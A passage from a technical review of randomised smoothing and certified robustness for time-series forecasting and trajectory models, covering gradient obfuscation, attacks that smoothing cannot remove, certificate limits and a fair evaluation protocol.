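A better method is to plot clean error against attacked error, with one point per setting, using data separate from the final test data. Schumann and colleagues' results for Trajectron++ at the roundabouts are an example. The errors are in metres, and the noise was the same in training and at inference.

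| Noise | Clean | 0.25 m attack | 1 m attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 4.99 | 6.34 |
| Positions, 0.25 m | 0.30 | 1.17 | 1.72 |
| Positions, 0.5 m | 0.48 | 1.36 | 2.27 |
| Positions, 1 m | 0.82 | 1.41 | 2.03 |
| Controls, 0.25 m | 0.38 | 0.49 | 1.10 |
| Controls, 0.5 m | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Controls, 1 m | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The defender can discard any setting that another one beats on both errors. For the weaker attack, this leaves three settings: no noise, position noise of 0.25 metres, and control noise of 0.25 metres. For the stronger attack, control noise of 0.5 metres also remains.

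The choice among the remaining settings depends on how common attacks are. Compared with no defence, control noise of 0.25 metres increases the clean error by 0.26 metres and reduces the error under the stronger attack by 5.23 metres. It lowers the average error only if the attacker manipulates more than about one prediction in 21. Attacks on real roads are probably far rarer, so the argument for smoothing has to be that one error of 6 metres does more harm than many small ones. A defender who relies on this argument should plot how often predictions miss by more than a dangerous distance, such as half a lane, on clean and attacked inputs.

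## When does smoothing fail to protect, and what is a fair test?

A plot of clean error against attacked error makes any defence look strong if the attack is weak. Testers can easily run a weak attack on a smoothed model by accident, because smoothing disrupts the gradients that attacks use. Even a strong attack may leave out the kinds of change that smoothing cannot remove.

### Attacking the wrong model

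The simplest mistake is to compute the attack on the base model and then apply it to the smoothed one. An example is the earlier model sin x + 0.1 sin 20x, smoothed with σ = 0.2. At x = 0.157 the ripple is falling steeply, so the base model's slope is −1.0, while the smoothed model's is +0.97. An attacker who wants a higher prediction and follows the base model's gradient therefore decreases x. With a budget of 0.05, this raises the base model's prediction by 0.035 but lowers the smoothed model's by 0.049.

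Moving the input up by 0.05 raises the smoothed prediction by 0.048, so at this point the smoothed model's prediction is easier to push up than the base model's. A tester would wrongly conclude that smoothing had defeated the attack.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues computed their attacks through the filter, and Yoon and colleagues computed theirs through the noise. In several of the other studies, it is unclear whether the attacks were computed through the defence.

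### Hidden gradients

An attack on the right model can still fail if the gradient it follows is useless. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine uncertified defences for image classifiers, all accepted at ICLR 2018 and reported to withstand white-box attacks. Seven seemed strong because their gradients were unhelpful to attackers, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

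Randomness made one defence look stronger than it was. Its classifier randomly resized and padded each image before labelling it. The developers' strongest attack used a small, fixed set of these changes and left accuracy at 32.8%. When Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over new random changes at every step, accuracy fell to zero.

The same averaging gives the correct gradient for a smoothed regression model, because the slope of an average is the average of the slopes:

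∇g(x) = E[∇f(x + e)]

In the sine example at x = 0, the slope at a single noisy copy has a mean of 0.98 and a standard deviation of 1.4, so it has the wrong sign about a third of the time. Averaging over 20 copies reduces this to about once in a thousand attempts. Attacking the median takes even more care because the gradient of a sample median comes from only the one or two copies in the middle of the ranking, however many copies the defender draws. The attacker therefore has to average over repeated medians or attack the mean instead.

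Preprocessing can also remove the gradient. If a defence rounds every demand reading to the nearest 10 megawatts, a tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded reading the same, so the gradient is zero. To get round this, Athalye and colleagues use the real preprocessing to compute the prediction, but compute the gradient as if the preprocessing returned its input unchanged. This gradient is inexact but good enough for an attack that takes many steps.

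A linear filter doesn't cause this problem because its gradient is exact. The adaptive wavelet filter of Shi and colleagues might, since it chooses a matching window from the customer's history and sometimes switches to a different forecast. Multi-step denoisers, like the one Bahari and colleagues describe, can make gradients vanish or explode. One of the nine image defences cleaned its inputs in a similarly long computation. Its developers reported 46% accuracy under attack, and Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 9%.

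Athalye and colleagues show that a good score against an ordinary gradient attack is weak evidence for a defence that involves randomness or abrupt choices. Their results don't count against a certificate, which holds for every attack within its radius.

They also list five warning signs of hidden gradients. In regression terms, a tester should be suspicious if:

- a one-step attack does more damage than PGD;
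- a black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one;
- random search finds damaging perturbations that PGD misses;
- a much larger budget does not increase the error;
- an attack with no limit cannot ruin the forecast.

Some of these signs have already appeared in forecasting. For example, black-box search beat PGD on TimeMoE. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some defences hide gradients without showing the five signs, which researchers had begun to treat as a sufficient test.

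### Changes that smoothing cannot remove

As the earlier filter examples showed, a symmetric average leaves a level shift unchanged. It also leaves a steady drift unchanged, except near the ends of the series.

Random noise is no better against a level shift. Many forecasting models subtract the average of the history before predicting and add it back afterwards, so raising every reading by 5 raises the forecast by 5. The forecast for each noisy copy also rises by 5, so the mean and median of those forecasts rise by 5 at any noise level.

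A drift in the input can cause a forecast error larger than the drift itself. If an attacker makes a meter read too high by an amount that grows steadily from zero to 5% over 96 hours, the error grows by only about 0.05 percentage points an hour. A forecaster that extends the trend will be 6.25% too high by the end of the following day. If it extends the trend by fitting a straight line, it is a linear model, so averaging over noise does not change its forecast.

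Better training can't fully solve this problem. Suppose demand will be 100, but the altered history is identical to a real one that preceded demand of 110. Whatever the model predicts from that history, its errors in the two cases add up to at least 10. To tell the cases apart, the defender needs other information, such as readings from a second meter.

The noise-based forecasting studies discussed so far do not report tests restricted to drifts or level shifts, so only the mathematics supports this argument. But attacks that favour smooth changes already exist. *Fre-CW* (2025) describes an earlier one, by Pialla and colleagues, that penalises roughness in the perturbation.

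A single large false observation can exceed any budget the defender planned for. A three-point mean turns one reading that is 300 units too high into three readings that are each 100 too high, so a forecaster that relies on the average level is misled just as much. With noise of σ = 10, the original error is 30 standard deviations, and the median certificate becomes useless. When Yoon and colleagues multiplied the latest exchange rate by ten, the forecast still moved nearly half as far with noise at both training and test time as it did without the defence.

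A simple range check or a running median would catch such a reading. The running median replaces each reading with the middle value of itself and its two neighbours, so the 400 in 100, 400, 100 becomes 100. Two false readings in a row defeat this filter, and like other centred filters, it can't process the latest reading until the next one arrives.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate holds for perturbations up to a given radius in a given norm. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, work out how much protection remains when the attacker's limit uses another norm. A Euclidean radius of r over d readings protects against changing every reading at once by up to r/√d. For 96 readings and a radius of 0.5, that is about 0.05 per reading. If the attacker's limit is on the sum of the absolute changes, the full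 radius of 0.5 still applies.

The certificate also assumes that the attacker acts at inference. An attacker who alters the training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model return a chosen forecast when a trigger pattern appears in the input. *TimeGuard* (2026) proposes a training method to prevent this. In one test on three forecasters, the attacker knew about the method and adapted to it. On inputs with the trigger, TimeGuard increased the average distance between the forecast and the attacker's target from 15.3 to 30.6 units. The error on clean inputs was almost the same, at 18.8 without TimeGuard and 18.4 with it.

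Randomised smoothing offers limited protection against poisoning. Its certificate holds for any base model, including a poisoned one, so it limits how far a small trigger can move the smoothed forecast. But the certificate does not show how the poison changed forecasts on untouched inputs, and it does not apply if the trigger is larger than the certified radius.

Cullen and colleagues object more broadly that a certificate does not show that an input is genuine, because attacked inputs can have one too. A classifier's certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class, even if the current prediction is wrong. If an attacker has moved the input well inside the wrong class, the certificate measures the distance back to the right one. They worry that users will hear "guaranteed" and neglect other protection, and they call the likely result security theatre.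 They also argue that certificates help attackers by showing where not to search, and recommend giving them only to trusted users.

Part of this objection is weaker for regression, because the median certificate also bounds the clean forecast if the attack stayed within the certified radius. However, the calculation cannot confirm that it did, and the clean forecast may itself be far from the truth.

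Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee still improves security, but they expect false confidence to outweigh that benefit. Whether it does depends on how the defender uses the guarantee. If an electricity company rejects every meter reading that differs from a second, trusted sensor by more than 2%, the attacker is limited to changes of 2% per reading. A certificate that covers changes of this size then limits the damage from whatever passes the check. Without such a check or a physical limit, the radius is only an assumption about the attacker.

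### A dataset where smoothing gave little protection

Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* that randomised smoothing sometimes protected time-series classifiers much less than expected. They trained classifiers with noise of σ = 0.4, smoothed them with the same noise at inference and attacked them with PGD. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on ChlorineConcentration (sensor readings in three classes) and CricketX (motion recordings in 12 classes).

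| Euclidean budget | Chlorine, undefended | Chlorine, smoothed | CricketX, undefended | CricketX, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 98% | 55% | 22% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 79% | 43% | 18% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 93% | 57% | 24% |
| 1 | 100% | 96% | 67% | 32% |

The failure on the chlorine data does not contradict the theory. For one network in the paper, the average certified radius at this noise level was 0.24 on the chlorine data and 0.81 on CricketX, so most of these attacks on the chlorine data were larger than a typical certificate covered. The paper does not mention averaging the attack's gradients over the noise, so the smoothed models may be more vulnerable than the table suggests.

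More noise increased the certified radius on the chlorine data but did not produce a useful classifier. As σ rose from 0.1 to 1.6, the same network's average radius grew from 0.14 to 3.2, while its accuracy fell from 82% to 55%. Two other types of network also ended at about 55%. A model that nearly always returned the most common class would produce this pattern. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that returns the same answer everywhere, which can have a certificate for every input.

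Dong and colleagues tried to strengthen the defence by hiding parts of each noisy series in five different ways and averaging the results. With a budget of 0.25, this reduced the attack success rate on the chlorine data from 55% to 24%, but with a budget of 1 the rate was still 84%. On CricketX, the method brought little or no improvement.

The percentages do not carry over to regression, where there is no class boundary and an attack can cause partial damage, but the underlying problem does. If the base model's outputs vary widely between noisy copies, the certified range for a forecast will be wide, just as the certified radius for a class is small. The difference between the two datasets also suggests that a σ chosen on one series may not work on another.

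### Norms that allow for timing

Comparing two series point by point can exaggerate small differences in timing. The series 0, 0, 5, 0, 0 and 0, 5, 0, 0, 0 contain the same spike one step apart, but the Euclidean distance between them is 7.1. Dynamic time warping (DTW) first stretches or compresses the series to find the best alignment, then measures the remaining difference. In this example, the spikes line up exactly, so the DTW distance is zero.

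Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, derived the first certificate in this distance. They applied it to anomaly detectors, which score a series and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Because the score is continuous, they could start from Chiang and colleagues' median bound, which gives a Euclidean radius r within which the alarm decision cannot change.

To convert r into a warping radius, they draw an envelope around the series. At each time step, its upper and lower edges are the highest and lowest readings within a few steps on either side. Warping can rearrange readings within this envelope almost for free, so the Euclidean guarantee has to cover the whole envelope before it can guarantee anything about warping. If R is the Euclidean size of the envelope and M is its largest width at any single step, both measured from the series itself, the certified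 warping radius is

√(M² + r² − R²) − M when r > R, and zero otherwise.

For a series of 50 readings that differ from their neighbours by up to 0.1, R is 0.71. A Euclidean radius of 0.5 then gives no warping certificate, while a radius of 1 gives one of 0.61. If the readings differ from their neighbours by up to 0.5, R is 3.5 and neither radius gives a certificate. Hourly electricity demand would be hard to certify because it rises and falls steeply every day.

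In the experiments, between 11% and almost 100% of inputs had a certificate above zero, depending on the dataset and detector. Some of the reported radii look too large. With 1,000 noisy copies, 99.9% confidence and σ = 0.5, the Euclidean radius cannot exceed about 1.23, and the warping radius is never larger than the Euclidean one. However, the paper lists maximum warping radii of up to 2.35. Its printed formula for the confidence bound has one term too many, which could be the reason.

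The team also attacked the detectors with a warping budget of 1. On one dataset, the attack cut an undefended detector's F1 score, which rises with anomalies found and falls with false alarms, from 0.68 to 0.08. Under attack, a detector with an ordinary Euclidean certificate scored 0.76, and the team's detector scored 0.95. A certificate describes a model's predictions without changing them, so the new distance cannot explain this gain by itself, and the median and denoiser probably do.

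The new distance solves only part of the problem for forecasters. An anomaly detector should usually ignore small shifts in time, because a heartbeat that arrives slightly late is still normal. But a demand forecaster should often respond to them, because a peak that arrives an hour early may be a sign of colder weather. Warping also doesn't reduce a constant error in every reading of a flat series. A forecaster needs a distance that matches what an attacker can do to its data. That distance might combine a small shift in time, a small error of scale and a limit on the number of false readings.

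### A test protocol

A fair test of a smoothing defence for regression could follow these steps:

1. State what the attacker knows and can change, in the units of the data. The attacker should know the filter, the noise distribution and any detector, but not the random draws used for the final prediction.
2. Check that the true outcome is still the right answer. Schumann and colleagues point out that earlier vehicle studies compared predictions from an altered path with a future that a car on that path might be unable to reach.
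3. Run PGD through the complete defence from several random starting points. Increase the number of steps and noisy copies until the damage stops growing.
4. Add a black-box attack, an attack computed on the base model, and separate tests with drifts, level shifts and single large errors.
5. Keep the most damaging perturbation for each input, then measure its effect with new noise. Otherwise the tester may select a perturbation that did well only because of lucky draws.

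Athalye and colleagues recommend taking the worst result for each input over all attacks, because reporting only the attack with the worst average result hides inputs that only an attack weaker on average can damage. They also object to limiting the attacker's computation artificially. A thorough attack with 100 steps, ten starting points and 100 noisy copies takes 100,000 gradient calculations for each input, so it is better to test fewer inputs thoroughly than to test many with a weak attack.

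The comparison should include the undefended model and versions with noise in training only, at inference only, and at both stages. Each defended version needs its own noise level, chosen on separate data so that their clean errors are about the same. If they all use the same σ, one may look more robust only because it lost more accuracy. The settings below, from Schumann and colleagues' roundabout tests with Trajectron++, have similar clean errors in metres.

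| Noise and placement | Clean | 0.25 m attack | 1 m attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls, 0.25 m, inference only | 0.53 | 2.82 | 4.88 |
| Positions, 0.5 m, inference only | 0.52 | 1.43 | 2.71 |
| Positions, 0.5 m, both | 0.48 | 1.36 | 2.27 |
| Controls, 0.5 m, both | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.93 |

At this clean error, adding noise training reduces the attacked error by only 5% to 16% with position noise, but by about 81% under both attacks with control noise. There is no training-only version to test whether a single prediction from the retrained model could do as well.

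Results should cover a range of attack budgets, including zero, because the ranking of defences can change as the budget grows. The certified error bound should be plotted with the error under attack. The true worst-case error lies between the two, apart from sampling error, so a wide gap means the attack is weak, the certificate is loose, or both.

The number of noisy copies affects both the result and the amount of computation needed. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, notes that certifying one input for a classifier usually takes 100,000 runs of the model. Many inputs need far fewer, but a defender who keeps checking the results and stops when they look favourable is more likely to issue a false certificate.

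Voráček avoids this by dividing the permitted chance of error among the checks. One version checks after 2, 4, 8, 16 copies and so on. If the total permitted error is α, the check after 2ᵏ copies may use α/(k(k + 1)), so the total never exceeds α however long the process runs. The method applies to yes-or-no questions, which the median certificate also uses. Suppose a defender wants to confirm that at least 69.1% of the noisy forecasts are below 52, and the true share is 95%. With α = 0.001, the check at 128 copies would almost always confirm it.

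A test report should separately give the number of copies used for an ordinary prediction and for a certificate, along with the time per forecast on stated hardware and any extra training time. A defence that takes 20 runs per forecast may be fast enough for a car, while one that takes 10,000 may suit only a forecast that a company makes once a day.
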